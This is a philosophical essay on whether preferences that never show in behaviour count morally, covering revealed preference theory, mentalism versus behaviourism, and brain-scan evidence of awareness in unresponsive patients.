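# Unobservable Preferences: Whether They Count Morally, and What Can Be Inferred About Wants from Behaviour

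## What it means for a preference to be observable

A preference is a person's ranking of one option or state of affairs above another. Economists use preferences to explain and predict what people choose, and many moral philosophers think a person's life goes better the more of their preferences are satisfied. Both groups need a way to find out what people prefer, and the usual way is to watch what people do.

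Suppose a woman eats cake at the same café most days but says she wants to eat salad. She also wants her family to scatter her ashes at sea instead of burying them in the family plot, but she has told nobody. Someone who only watched her would conclude that she prefers cake to salad, and would conclude nothing about the ashes. Whether this observer is wrong about her depends partly on what a preference is, and people use the word in more than one way.

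### Felt desires, judgements and dispositions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines preferences as subjective comparative evaluations of the form "A prefers X to Y". They are subjective because they belong to someone, so salad may be better for the woman whether or not she prefers it. They are comparative because they rank one thing against another, whereas "desired" applies to one thing at a time. The definition does not specify what kind of thing the evaluation is. For the woman in the café, it could be at least three different things, and they do not agree.

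A person who sees a cake behind glass and feels drawn to it has a felt desire. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, calls this desire in the "genuine-attraction" sense, meaning that the person finds the thing appealing, is at least somewhat enthusiastic about it and tends to view it with pleasure. It need not be a bodily appetite, since people can have the same attitude towards a job offer or their candidate's winning an election. Felt desires yield a ranking only when one attraction is stronger than another.

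A woman who orders cake in a café, and would order it again tomorrow, has a disposition to choose it. Her hypothetical choices determine how she ranks the options. If the café ran out of cake she would take a scone, and if there were no scones either she would take soup, so she ranks cake first, scone second and soup third. This ranking doesn't show how much more she wants the cake than the scone.

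She also thinks salad would be the better lunch, all things considered. This is a comparative judgement, closer to a belief than to a craving, and she can hold it for years without feeling drawn to salad or ordering one.

Everyday uses of "want" support these distinctions. Heathwood borrows a case from Justin Gosling, in which a man longs to go for a walk after a morning's work. He gets a note from a deeply depressed friend and, with a sinking heart, goes to sit with him instead. Afterwards he says that he did not want to visit his friend at all. A listener might object that he was free to take the walk, so he must have wanted the visit more. Both seem right, which is hard to explain unless "want" has two senses, one tied to attraction and one tied to voluntary action.

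Felt desire, judgement and disposition can each conflict with the other two. In another of Heathwood's cases, you crave the last slice of pizza, tell your friend that you are full, and never regret it. Your felt desire conflicts with your judgement and disposition here, whereas in the café case it was the judgement that conflicted with the other two. Warren Quinn imagined a man with a brute disposition to turn on any radio he sees switched off. We can easily picture this man finding nothing attractive in the radios and seeing no point in turning them on.

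So "she prefers cake" is true of the woman's attractions and habits but false of her considered judgement. An observer who infers from her orders that she thinks cake is the better lunch attributes to her a preference she does not have. Inferring from her words that she prefers salad can also be a mistake. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* (2006) points out that a person who reports a preference may be confused, misinformed or trying to fit in with social convention. Perhaps she talks about salad because her friends do, for example.

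### Four degrees of observability

Her preferences also differ in how easily others could discover them. We can call the degrees expressed, latent, silent and undetectable.

An expressed preference is one that the person has acted on or stated. Her preferences for the cake and the salad are both expressed, although the evidence for the first is a stack of receipts and the evidence for the second is her word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways of taking her word: it can count as one more piece of behaviour, like her orders, or as a report from someone with privileged access to her own mind. She has special authority to say that her orders don't reflect what she prefers only if her word is such a report.

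A latent preference is one that a person has not expressed but would act on or state given the chance. The wish about the ashes is latent if she would write it down for a solicitor who asked. Many preferences must be latent, because nobody ever faces most of the possible pairs of options. Some concern outcomes that nobody could choose between, such as which prize to win in a lottery, so people can express them only by stating them.

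Silence is also what one would expect from a person who has no preference. Someone who knows which of five objects she likes best has no need to rank the other four, and her ranking may have real gaps. If a gap could close in only one way once she thought about the matter, it is fair to say that she already had the preference. Other gaps could close in several ways. For example, a woman who had never thought about what should happen to her ashes might form a preference only when a solicitor asked her.

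A silent preference has no outlet in behaviour but leaves a trace in the brain that someone could detect. Suppose that a stroke leaves the woman conscious but permanently unable to move or speak. She may still prefer the sea to the family plot, but anyone trying to find out would have to look for evidence in her brain. Smith, Bernheim, Camerer and colleagues (2014) tested something much more modest in *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences without Choices*. According to TheJournal.ie, their volunteers looked at pictures of 100 snacks in a brain scanner without making any decisions, then chose between 50 pairs of snacks and rated how much they liked each one. The researchers built models that predicted choices from the earlier brain responses, and the models also worked for new snacks and new groups of people. TheJournal.ie gives a success rate of 68.2%, where guessing would be right half the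 time.

This falls well short of detecting a wish about a funeral. The method also depends on behaviour more than the title suggests, because the researchers needed people's actual choices to work out which brain responses went with which preferences. In a later project, *Neurally Revealed Preference and Beliefs over Resolving Uncertainty*, Bucher, Yan and colleagues try to extend the economists' method from choices to a brain signal that depends on how much reward a person expects. This too needs an established link between the signal and what people expect before anyone can infer a preference from it.

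An undetectable preference is one that no act, word or measurement would ever reveal. There are probably a great many preferences that today's instruments can't detect, but there may be none that are undetectable in principle. If every mental state depends on some state of the brain, as is commonly assumed, then two people with different preferences must differ physically, and an ideal instrument could register the difference, though that alone wouldn't tell us what the difference meant. Anyone who believes that some preferences are undetectable in principle has to explain what makes it true that a person has one.

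The line between latent and silent preferences is not entirely firm, because it depends on what counts as being "given the chance". The paralysed woman would state her wish if a doctor cured her, so if the cure counts as a chance, her preference is latent rather than silent. Some disputes about hidden preferences may be about how far-fetched a hypothetical choice can be and still count as something the person would do.

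Whether others can observe a preference is a separate question from whether it counts if the person never learns that it was satisfied. The funeral example makes the two easy to confuse, because the woman would not see her ashes scattered even if she had told the whole family her wish. Forrester (2023), in *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism*, discusses the second question as an "epistemic requirement on well-being". Someone can campaign in public for a distant forest and never hear that it survived, while someone who hopes in secret for an outcome may watch it happen. What follows concerns only whether others can detect the preference.

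### Three claims about behaviour

Talk of observing preferences tends to run together three claims:

- Behaviour is the only evidence of preferences.
- Preferences are nothing but behaviour.
- Only preferences that show in behaviour count morally.

The claim about evidence concerns how one person finds out what another prefers. Behaviourism about preferences is the claim that preferences are nothing more than patterns in actual or possible choices. According to its main rival, mentalism, they are real mental states that help to cause choices. The claim about what counts concerns moral weight, which is how much satisfying or frustrating a preference bears on what ought to be done.

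The question of which preferences can be observed is easily confused with the question of which ones count morally. Murray Rothbard's essay *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* starts from "demonstrated preference", the idea that a man's preferences can be deduced from what he has chosen in action. On this view, if he spends an hour at a concert instead of a film, he ranked the concert higher. The essay then bases welfare analysis on this concept, so the rule for finding preferences also determines which ones count towards people's good. Cost-benefit analysis, which compares a policy's gains and losses in money, can lead to the same confusion. In *Preferences in Their Place*, Lenman quotes a definition on which value expresses individuals' preferences, "customarily shown by their behaviour in markets". He rightly warns that "customarily" covers a diversity of methods,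 but an analyst who used market behaviour alone would give the woman's wish about her ashes a value of zero.

Heathwood suggests one reason for the slide. Economists have wanted an account of welfare that makes it measurable, and choices are easier to measure than attractions. As he says, this is no indication that the account is true.

Someone can accept the claim about evidence and reject the other two, as the case of the woman in the café shows. Suppose other people could only ever learn about her preferences from her orders, words and gestures. (Her own knowledge is an exception, since she did not discover her wish about the ashes by watching herself. Brain scans may be another, though so far researchers have had to calibrate them against choices.) Her preferences might still be states of mind that help to explain why she keeps ordering cake, with the receipts only as evidence of them.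 A behaviourist can answer that her wish about the ashes is just her disposition to write it down if someone asked. The claim about evidence does not settle whether that answer works, which is a central question in the dispute over revealed preference theory. That theory ascribes preferences to people based on what they chose when other options were available.

Whether a preference is observable also doesn't decide whether it counts morally. If her family buries the ashes in the plot, nobody is to blame, because nobody could have known she wanted something else. The burial could still have gone against something that mattered, because blame depends on what the family could find out, while the moral weight of her wish may not. This doesn't show that the wish has moral weight, only that the limits of the family's evidence leave the question open.

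The claims are partly connected. If preferences were patterns of choice, only facts about choice could settle what anyone prefers, so behaviourism supports the claim about evidence. But a behaviourist who includes possible choices can give the ashes full moral weight. And a mentalist might still want officials to count only expressed preferences, because officials who may act on unexpressed ones have too much room to make them up.

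### What preference-based ethics requires

The moral claim matters most to people who think that ethics is, at least in part, about giving people what they want. The simplest version of this view, the desire-fulfilment theory, concerns one person's good. Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* defines it as the view that getting what they want is good in itself for people, and not getting it is bad in itself for them. Most defenders add that the stronger the desire, the more its satisfaction benefits the person.

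Preference utilitarianism extends this to everyone an action affects, so the right action is the one that best satisfies all their preferences taken together. The Center on Long-Term Risk illustrates it with a universe of two inhabitants. Chris cares only about building domino towers, and Dorothy cares only about preventing them. Because Dorothy's conviction is twice as strong, on this view the towers should not be built. In the same essay, the Center also gives weight to wants that their owner cannot put into words, such as those of a mouse in pain. Such preferences are unstated, but an injured mouse usually shows in its behaviour that something is wrong.

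Weighing Chris's preferences against Dorothy's takes more than a ranking of options for each of them. Choices between gambles can supply some of the missing information. If the woman is indifferent between a certain scone and a lottery with a 70% chance of cake and a 30% chance of soup, then on the standard theory of choice under risk, the scone is seven tenths of the way from soup to cake on her own scale of preference. That scale does not show whether her wish for cake is stronger or weaker than another customer's, so a preference utilitarian needs comparisons between people that their separate choices do not supply.

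Few philosophers hold that satisfying every preference makes a person better off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two common responses. Some theorists exclude certain preferences, such as malevolent ones. Others replace a person's actual preferences with those she would have after calm deliberation with full information, although there seems to be no easy way to work out what those would be. People also choose partly out of concern for others, or from tradition or principle. If "preference" covers everything that moves people to choose, satisfying their preferences will not always make them better off. Limiting the term to what does make them better off would leave some of their choices not fully explained.

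These problems are practical for anyone whose job is to serve another person's wants. *Taking unconsidered preferences seriously* (2006) describes the convention in economics of valuing public policies by each person's own preferences, and the evidence that coherent, considered preferences often do not exist. Suppose a government is considering a tax on cake. Going by the woman's purchases, the tax harms her, but going by what she says about salad, it might help her. The government cannot choose between the two using more purchase data alone, because the choice is partly a moral one. It also needs evidence of whether she means what she says, which a moral theory cannot provide.

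A doctor treating her after the stroke would face the same two questions with less evidence. He might be sure that her unspoken wishes count morally but not know what they are. He might also know that she ignored years of dietary advice, but not whether she cared little about living longer or found it hard to resist cake.

A woman may order cake for lunch every day while wishing she ordered salad. Engineers can build a machine that infers her wants from her past orders, using inverse reinforcement learning, and then orders for her. But someone must first decide whether to count those orders as what she wants or as lapses from it. If the designers count only what her behaviour shows, the machine will order cake every day. If they let it infer wants that her behaviour doesn't show, it may discover that she wishes for salad, or it may infer a wish she never had and order lunches she neither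 likes nor thinks she should eat.

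## Whether preferences are anything more than patterns of choice

In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson proposed a theory of what shoppers buy that made no mention of what they want. Earlier economists had explained purchases by utility, the pleasure or satisfaction that goods bring, but nobody knew how to measure it. Many had therefore come to assume only that people rank goods, preferring cake to soup, for example, without asking by how much. They still took these rankings to be evaluations in people's minds. Samuelson wanted to start again by "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). According to *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck 2024), he thought that a science built on something unmeasurable had shaky foundations, and he hoped to derive the same results from purchases alone.

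### The weak axiom and what followed

The older theory judged choices consistent if they fitted an underlying ranking. Samuelson needed a test of consistency that used only the choices. Under his weak axiom of revealed preference, a shopper who buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another must never buy the second basket when she could afford the first. In symbols, if she buys basket x at prices p and a different basket y at prices q, then p·x ≥ p·y implies q·x > q·y, where p·x is the cost of x at prices p.

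Suppose the woman from the café finds cakes at £1 and salads at £2, or prices (1, 2). She buys four cakes and one salad, the basket (4, 1), for £6. Two of each, or (2, 2), would also have cost £6, so she has revealed a preference for (4, 1) over (2, 2). A month later the prices are (2, 1) and she buys (2, 2) for £6. Her choices are consistent, because (4, 1) would now cost £9. But suppose the prices had been (1, 3). Then (2, 2) would have cost £8 and (4, 1) only £7, and by buying (2, 2) she would have violated the axiom. Liking the two baskets equally wouldn't explain this choice, since she would have paid an extra pound for a basket she liked no better.

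A violation shows that no fixed ranking of the baskets fits both purchases, but it doesn't show why. She may have stopped liking cake or had a guest.

The weak axiom compares baskets only two at a time, so choices can satisfy it and still be circular. Suppose soup is also on sale. Basket A is two cakes and a salad, basket B is two salads and a soup, and basket C is a cake and two soups.

| Week | Prices of cake, salad, soup | Cost of A | Cost of B | Cost of C | She buys |
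|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £2, £1, £2 | £5 | £4 | £6 | A |
| 2 | £2, £2, £1 | £6 | £5 | £4 | B |
| 3 | £1, £2, £2 | £4 | £6 | £5 | C |

A shopper may reveal, through three purchases, a preference for A over B, B over C and C over A. No two of these purchases violate the weak axiom of revealed preference, but no ranking could produce all three. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker solved this problem with the strong axiom, which rules out cycles of any length.

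The gap mattered because Samuelson had claimed, in a line Wong quotes, that his starting point gave "all the elements of the previous analysis". It left out a symmetry between goods that the older theory implied. If a shopper is compensated for lost purchasing power, a small rise in the price of cake changes her demand for salad by the same amount as an equal rise in the price of salad changes her demand for cake. Of the two axioms, only the strong one implies this symmetry. According to Beck, Samuelson at first could not see that the omission was important. After Houthakker's proof, he said he had always wanted a theory with all the empirical implications of the old one.

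In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from the finite set of purchases a real shopper makes. His method is to find a number for each basket, and a value for an extra pound on each shopping trip, such that no basket is worth more than the one bought on that trip plus the value of the difference in price. On the woman's first trip, (2, 2) cost the same as (4, 1), which she bought, so the number for (2, 2) must not be higher than the number for (4, 1). When she later bought (2, 2) at prices (2, 1), (4, 1) cost £3 more, so its number may be higher by up to the value of £3. If an extra pound is worth 1, the numbers can be 2 for (4, 1) and 1 for (2, 2). At prices (1, 3), however, (4, 1) cost £1 less than (2, 2), the basket she bought, so its number would have to be lower. The first trip rules that out, so no numbers work.

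Economists fit utility functions to recorded choices and use them to predict choices not yet observed. The person choosing needn't have utility numbers in her head, and values of 20 and 1 would fit her choices as well as 2 and 1 if an extra pound were also assigned more utility. Samuelson said in his Nobel lecture that economists can gain from describing behaviour as the solution to a maximising problem, just as physicists find it useful to say that Galileo's ball rolls down a slope as if to minimise a certain integral.

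### A method, a rule about evidence and a definition

Beck distinguishes three things that people call revealed preference theory. The first is a research programme that develops methods for deriving utility functions from choices. The second is the thesis that economists should consider only people's choices as evidence. The third is behaviourism about preferences, restricted to economics. An economist who accepts this third view can still tell a waiter that she prefers red wine and mean that she likes it more. She claims only that "prefer" has a different, technical meaning in her models.

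The revealed preference programme can succeed whatever preferences are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that economists have largely not followed Samuelson in eliminating the mind from economics, and that he may later have changed his own view. But some still defend stricter theses, most famously Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, who hold that choices are the only evidence for or against an economic theory, and that two theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory.

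Gul and Pesendorfer argue that economists can forget the psychological discovery that inspired a new economic theory, because the theory either predicts new choices, which economists can test by looking at choices, or adds nothing. The blog post *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (2015) reprints the passage. Gul and Pesendorfer apply the same reasoning to how much a person dislikes risk, which in their view no physiological examination could measure.

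Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, argue that treating preferences as nothing more than patterns of choice confuses a theory's evidence with its content. Archaeologists use pots as evidence, for example, but their theories are about how people lived. Dietrich and List also point out that what scientists can observe changes as instruments improve, so no discipline should permanently fix what counts as evidence.

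The dilemma also overlooks that evidence can help economists decide between theories before they observe more choices. An economist with two receipts may have several theories that fit both but predict different purchases next week. If the woman tells him that she bought the salads for a guest, he has a reason to expect cake next week. Gul and Pesendorfer are right that a theory of choice must ultimately be judged by choices, but that doesn't mean economists should ignore other evidence until then. *How mindless is standard economics really?* (2009) goes further and argues that standard economics already has content that no general choice procedure could reveal.

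### What Sam thought she was eating

Most philosophers of economics reject the behaviourist definition, and one of their two main reasons concerns belief. In an example that Beck takes from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi paste because she thinks it is avocado. Anyone who concludes that she prefers spoonfuls of wasabi will be wrong, and will make bad predictions about her. We can infer her preference from her choice only if we know what she believed, so it seems that the preference and the choice can't be the same thing.

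A behaviourist can answer by including Sam's belief in the circumstances of her choice. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts that this brings in a little mentalism, but only about the options. As Beck describes Thoma's proposal, an economist should describe options to fit the chooser's beliefs about them, and should mention any feature that would change her choice if she believed it was present. On this description, Sam chose to eat what she believed was a spoonful of avocado, so we need not attribute a taste for wasabi to her. Her preference is still only a matter of what she chooses, and the economist makes no claim about what motivated her.

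Beck thinks this account still relies on the motives, only under another name. If believing that a paste is wasabi would change Sam's choice, the obvious explanation is that Sam cares whether it is wasabi. So an economist who must find out which features make a difference to Sam is finding out what her preferences respond to.

This refutation seems too quick to me, because someone could vary a feature and learn that it changes Sam's choices without having any view about why.

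Thoma's proposal does, however, require giving up the thesis about evidence. A receipt would not show that Sam mistook the wasabi for avocado. An observer would have to ask her or infer her belief from her behaviour, and inferring it generally requires knowing what she prefers, although some algorithms estimate beliefs and preferences together using further assumptions. The argument from belief therefore shows that preferences cannot be inferred from choices alone, but it does not refute the view that preferences are patterns of choice among options as the chooser sees them.

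### Politeness, principle and habit

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen has made a different complaint since *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973), which is that economists give each person one ranking and expect it to describe her choices, interests, welfare and idea of what ought to be done. In *Rational Fools* (1977), he writes that someone with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool" (quoted in the blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality*, 2006). He argues that economists have to make room for commitment, as when someone keeps a promise even though doing so leaves her worse off.

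Dietrich and List discuss one of Sen's later examples. A dinner guest who likes large apples is offered a large, a medium and a small one, and politely takes the medium. When the large apple is gone, he takes the small one. He has now chosen medium over small and small over medium, which breaks the weak axiom, though his reasoning is sound. An economist can restore consistency by including in each option's description whether the apple is the largest on offer, since the guest never takes the largest. But the economist then needs to know that this matters to the guest. Without some limit on such redescriptions, the axiom would forbid nothing, because if every option's description included the date, no one would ever face the same option twice.

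The new description also leaves the guest's motive open. He might care about manners, or want his hosts to approve of him. Dietrich and List point out that these explanations can fit the same choices of apple but differ in what the guest would truthfully report or do elsewhere. For example, a guest who only wanted approval might take the large apple when the hosts had left the room.

Habit causes a similar problem. If the woman orders cake because she ordered it yesterday, her orders may be perfectly consistent but reveal little about what she finds attractive. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, counts it in behaviourism's favour that a theory that ignores the causes of choices can cover them all, whether people choose from habit, impulse, obligation or careful thought. Researchers have even applied the theory to rats and pigeons.

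Someone forecasting cake sales benefits from treating habitual and heartfelt orders alike, but doing so discards information needed to judge what is good for the woman ordering the cake. The behaviourist's definition therefore remains useful for prediction despite Sen's criticism. The criticism does undermine the assumption that whatever ranking fits a person's choices also measures her welfare.

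### Coffee on Monday, tea on Tuesday

Thoma also argues against mentalism. In her example, she drinks coffee one morning and tea the next, though both are in the house. Her flatmate can easily explain this by saying that she prefers the taste of coffee but wanted to stay calm for an important meeting on the second day. If he models her choices as "coffee" against "tea", however, he gets a contradiction. He has to distinguish coffee on a quiet day from coffee before a meeting, and then perhaps add how nice the tea is, whether the milk is running out and whether she is late.

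The flatmate's explanation refers to simple attitudes, such as liking the taste of coffee, whereas the model contains preferences between long, detailed descriptions of situations. Thoma doubts that people usually have mental states that match these preferences. On a quiet morning she just likes coffee and drinks it, without first forming a view about tea on meeting days. She concludes that the preferences in the model are better understood as summaries of choices, from which we can infer the simpler attitudes that explain those choices.

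This is a good argument against anyone who thinks that people consciously form every preference an economist ascribes to them. It doesn't count against Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics who defines preferences as total comparative evaluations, or rankings that take in everything the person considers relevant. He accepts that nobody has a complete ranking of this kind and treats it as an idealisation. He also replies that choices are no more detailed than attitudes. Thoma only drank coffee one day and tea the next, and modellers supply the detail, whichever view of preference they hold.

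Beck replies that a mental state needn't be conscious. According to functionalism, a state counts as mental because of the causal role it plays, much as a device counts as a thermostat because it controls the heating. Whatever state in Thoma leads her to choose coffee on quiet days and tea before meetings could be her preference, even if she is aware of only part of it. Functionalists can also leave the details to psychologists, so black-boxing is not an advantage unique to behaviourism.

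Beck adds that the two views differ over what a model commits us to. Suppose the flatmate has watched her only on quiet days and concludes that she always prefers coffee. His conclusion fits every choice he has seen, but as a claim about what produces her choices it is already false, although no choice before a meeting has yet revealed the error. This counts against a behaviourist who considers only actual choices. A behaviourist who includes possible choices can say that the flatmate is wrong about what she would choose before a meeting, so the example doesn't decide between that view and Beck's.

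### Whether a pattern can explain its parts

The other main objection to behaviourism is that it leaves preferences unable to cause choices. Economists often say that people bought something because they preferred it. But if a preference is only a pattern of choices, "She ordered cake because she prefers cake" means that she ordered cake because she regularly orders cake, and that pattern can't have caused the orders that make it up.

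Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that not every explanation has to cite a cause. Some explain by unifying, which means showing that many separate facts fit a single pattern. Thoma quotes an early defence of the same idea by the economist Ian Little, who wrote in 1949 that a map of England does explain the terrain, although its makers used nothing but the terrain to draw it. This seems partly right, since a walker can learn from a map that the hill in front of her belongs to a long ridge. But she can't learn from it what pushed the ridge up, and economists who cite preferences often want a causal explanation of that kind.

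A behaviourist might still be able to supply causes if some choices cause others. On one popular account, X causes Y if changing X, and nothing else that bears on Y, would change Y. A woman who picks coffee over tea will usually also pick a coin toss for coffee over a coin toss for tea. Beck asks what would happen if someone changed only the first choice. If a stranger jogged her arm so that her hand landed on the tea, she would presumably still want the coin toss for coffee, because whatever inclined her to coffee would not have changed. That inclination, not the movement of her hand, caused both of her original choices. If the behaviourist says that changing a preference means changing the inclination too, it is hard to see how the view still differs from functionalism.

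A behaviourist can also reply that circumstances cause choices, and that a preference is a summary of which circumstances lead to which choices. Beck tests this on a case from the philosopher Francesco Guala. Neither Tony nor Vince gives money for the neighbourhood Christmas fair. Tony expects that nobody else will give, and is sorry that there will be no fair. Vince hates Christmas fairs. A behaviourist can describe the difference by saying that Tony would give if he expected others to. But Tony's regret is evidence of this even before anyone has seen him give, and the behaviourist has no simple explanation of why. On the mentalist's account, Tony regrets the loss of the fair because he wants it, and the same want would lead him to contribute.

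The objection from causes therefore succeeds against anyone who says preferences are just patterns of choice and also uses them to explain what caused the choices. An economist who only wants to predict sales can accept the objection and still treat preferences as patterns of choice.

Dietrich and List offer a more ambitious argument for mentalism. In any normal science, they say, people provisionally accept as real whatever their best theories are committed to, which is why physicists accept electrons. Economics is a normal science, and its best theories contain relations that play the role of preferences and beliefs, so economists should accept that preferences and beliefs are real too.

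This argument needs more support, because a successful theory describes Galileo's ball as minimising something, and nobody concludes that the ball has a goal. Dietrich and List would say that preferences differ because they motivate people, which is a sign of a mental state. But a behaviourist denies that the rankings in economic models motivate anyone, and Thoma's example of coffee and tea is meant to show that they don't. The cases of Tony and the jogged arm answer her better, since they give reasons to think that something in people produces their choices and also shows itself in other ways.

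### Why a definition for prediction doesn't settle what matters

Suppose an economist wants to forecast revenue from the tax on cake. She needs to know how many fewer slices the woman will buy at the higher price, but not whether the woman adores cake or orders it without thinking. For this purpose, the economist may reasonably define "preference" as a pattern of choice, though her forecast leaves open whether the tax would be good for the woman.

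Gul and Pesendorfer do allow economists a little evaluation. According to Dietrich and List, they let economists ask whether an outcome is efficient relative to people's revealed preferences, meaning that no change could give one person more of what her choices favour without giving someone else less. Like Rothbard's step from demonstrated preference to welfare, using this standard to evaluate outcomes needs a moral argument, such as one about respecting people's own decisions. Ignoring psychology is useful in forecasting, but that doesn't provide the moral argument. Research on systematic mistakes has prompted other economists to look for standards of welfare that give some choices less weight.

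Mentalism doesn't settle what matters either. Hausman's total evaluations include everything that moves a person to choose except beliefs and constraints. As Beck notes, this makes it almost true by definition that people with accurate beliefs choose what they prefer. The woman knows what cake is and can afford the salad, so she prefers cake on Hausman's definition, just as she does on the behaviourist's. Her opinion that salad would be the better lunch is also a mental state, but it isn't what Hausman means by her preference. Anyone who thinks this opinion should count for more than her orders has to argue that it matters more to her good, because that doesn't follow from the claim that preferences are in the mind.

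## Whether a preference that never shows in behaviour can count morally

Suppose the woman from the café has had her stroke. She is awake and thinking clearly but cannot move or speak, and a nurse has left the radio in her room tuned to a station she can't stand. She would much prefer silence, but nobody can know this.

If the nurse happened to switch the radio off, it seems that things would go better for her. Yet her preference for silence has never shown in anything she did. Since no definition of preference settles what matters morally, behaviourists and mentalists alike can ask whether a preference must show in behaviour before it counts. Someone who thinks so might require any of the following:

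- **Expression:** a preference counts only if the person has acted on it or stated it.
- **Disposition:** a preference counts only if the person would act on it or state it, given the chance.
- **Detectability:** a preference counts only if someone could in principle find out about it, by any means at all, including measurements of the brain.

Someone who gives up on expression can fall back on disposition, and then on detectability, so each requirement needs its own test.

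### Losing the power to move

A preference can count morally even if the person who has it cannot express it. Suppose a stroke has left a woman with no control over her muscles, and the radio in her room is playing a station she dislikes. Before the stroke, she could have asked the nurse to turn it off, and her dislike would have counted. Losing the ability to move didn't make the station any less irritating to her, so her preference still counts.

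A defender might reply that a preference counts if it was expressed at some time in the past. This would cover whatever she told people before the stroke, but the radio arrived afterwards, and she never told anyone about her ashes. The amended rule also makes moral weight depend on chance. If two women want their ashes scattered at sea, and a solicitor happens to ask only one of them, the other woman's wish has no weight under the rule.

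If wants counted morally only when expressed, people could reduce their obligations to someone by disabling her. Suppose an anaesthetist gives a patient the drug that stops her muscles moving but forgets the one that puts her to sleep. She feels the whole operation and desperately wants the surgeon to stop. On this view, the paralysing drug would remove one objection to the operation, that it goes against her wishes. In fact the drug makes her situation worse, because it prevents her from asking for help.

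The argument assumes that the injury left her mind intact. A doctor can't take that for granted, because damage severe enough to stop all movement may also affect the mind, and a woman who can no longer find anything irritating has no preference about the radio. So it matters whether there are real patients who can't respond but can still think.

### Patients who follow commands only in a scanner

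There appear to be many such patients. Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024) studied 353 adults with severe brain injuries at six centres in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*. Staff tested the patients at the bedside for responses such as moving when asked. Within a week, the patients also had a brain scan, a scalp electrode recording (EEG), or both. During these tests, staff gave them a mental task, such as imagining that they were playing tennis or opening and closing a hand. The automated analysis would register a response only if a patient understood the instruction, remembered it and kept at the task for minutes.

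Of the 241 patients who followed no commands at the bedside, 60 (25%) followed them on at least one of the brain tests. Thirty-two of these had already shown some other sign of awareness, such as following a moving object with their eyes. The other 28 were among 140 patients whom the bedside examination had classed as unconscious, so about one in five of those 140 seem to have been aware.

The tests also miss people. Of 112 patients who followed commands at the bedside, only 43 (38%) did so on the brain tests. *Can she hear me?* (Hawkins, 2026) describes a patient in an earlier study whose scan showed no response. She later recovered enough to tell the researchers that she had understood the task and tried to do it.

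However, some of the 60 may have been false positives. In *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following on Electroencephalograms*, Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues (2026) rebuilt ten published methods and ran them on EEGs from hospital patients who had been given no commands, so every positive result was a mistake. Seven of the methods flagged between 0% and 6.9% of patients, but the other three flagged between 14% and 23%. Bodien and colleagues cite the method with the highest rate, from 2011, among those their centres had tried on healthy volunteers, though it is unclear how many of the 60 results depended on it.

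Suppose that 20 of every 100 unresponsive patients can follow commands and that a test detects 18 of them. If it also wrongly flags 23% of the other 80, or about 18 patients, about half of its positive results will be wrong. Gorenshtein and colleagues traced the problem with the 2011 method to a calculation that treated several measurements taken during one command as if they were independent. After they corrected this, the method flagged only 0.8% of new patients who had received no commands, and it still detected 93.4% of sessions in which stroke patients had been imagining movements.

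Repeated testing makes a false positive more likely. With one of the methods, 14.1% of patients had a false positive on a single run, and 62.9% had at least one over seven runs. At the six centres, among patients with no response at the bedside, 46% of those who had both a scan and an EEG tested positive on at least one, compared with 18% of those who had only a scan and 13% of those who had only an EEG. Bodien and colleagues suggest that using both methods detects more of the patients who are aware. That is plausible, but the higher rate may also partly reflect the added chance of a false positive from a second test.

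The rate also varied from 2% to 45% between centres, and the patients were not a random sample, so 25% is a rough figure. It is still unlikely that all 60 results were errors, because most of the EEG methods made few mistakes and some patients had only a scan. Tests that use near-infrared light to track blood oxygen in the brain have given similar results. In *Near-Infrared Spectroscopy to Assess Covert Volitional Brain Activity in Intensive Care*, 8 of 23 clinically unresponsive patients showed brain activity on command. In the largest study reviewed in *Towards the use of functional near-infrared spectroscopy as an assessment tool*, 7 of 50 patients with no behavioural signs of awareness showed signs of it on the brain test.

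These results are evidence of awareness, but they provide very little information about preferences. A patient who imagines tennis on request has understood the request and complied. She presumably prefers some things to others, but nobody can tell from this whether she is in pain, hates the radio or wants her doctors to keep her alive. Asking her questions would reveal more. *From detection to decision* describes research in which patients' brain activity during different mental tasks served as yes-or-no answers. But according to Hawkins, these patients tire easily and their attention fluctuates, so few could manage the discussion that informed consent requires. Relatives usually decide for a patient, based on what she once said or what they know of her values.

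Such patients make it even harder to believe that a preference must be expressed to count. If a woman in a scanner imagines tennis to mean "yes, turn it off", she has expressed a preference without moving. Another woman may have the same wish for silence but no way to express it, since only a few academic centres can do these tests. Her wish surely doesn't matter less because she is in a different hospital.

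### Beings who would never show what they feel

The paralysed woman's preference meets the disposition requirement, because she would ask for silence if a doctor cured her or put her in a scanner that could detect her request. To test the requirement, we need someone who has a preference but would not express it under any circumstances.

In the 1960s the philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a community of Super-Spartans, who feel pain and dislike it as much as anyone does but have trained themselves never to wince or cry out. In his more extreme version, they won't admit to knowing what pain is. Galen Strawson went further with his Weather Watchers, intelligent beings rooted to the ground who care intensely about the weather. They hope for sun and are disappointed by rain, but they have no muscles, no speech and no disposition to behave in any way.

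The Super-Spartans are the weaker counterexample. A Super-Spartan in pain wants it to stop, but he hides this because he wants even more to keep his composure. He still has an urge to cry out from the pain, and he would do so if he cared less about appearances. A defender can therefore say that the Super-Spartan is disposed to express his preference. But then being "given the chance" includes having different values from his own, and a requirement that allows that much excludes very little.

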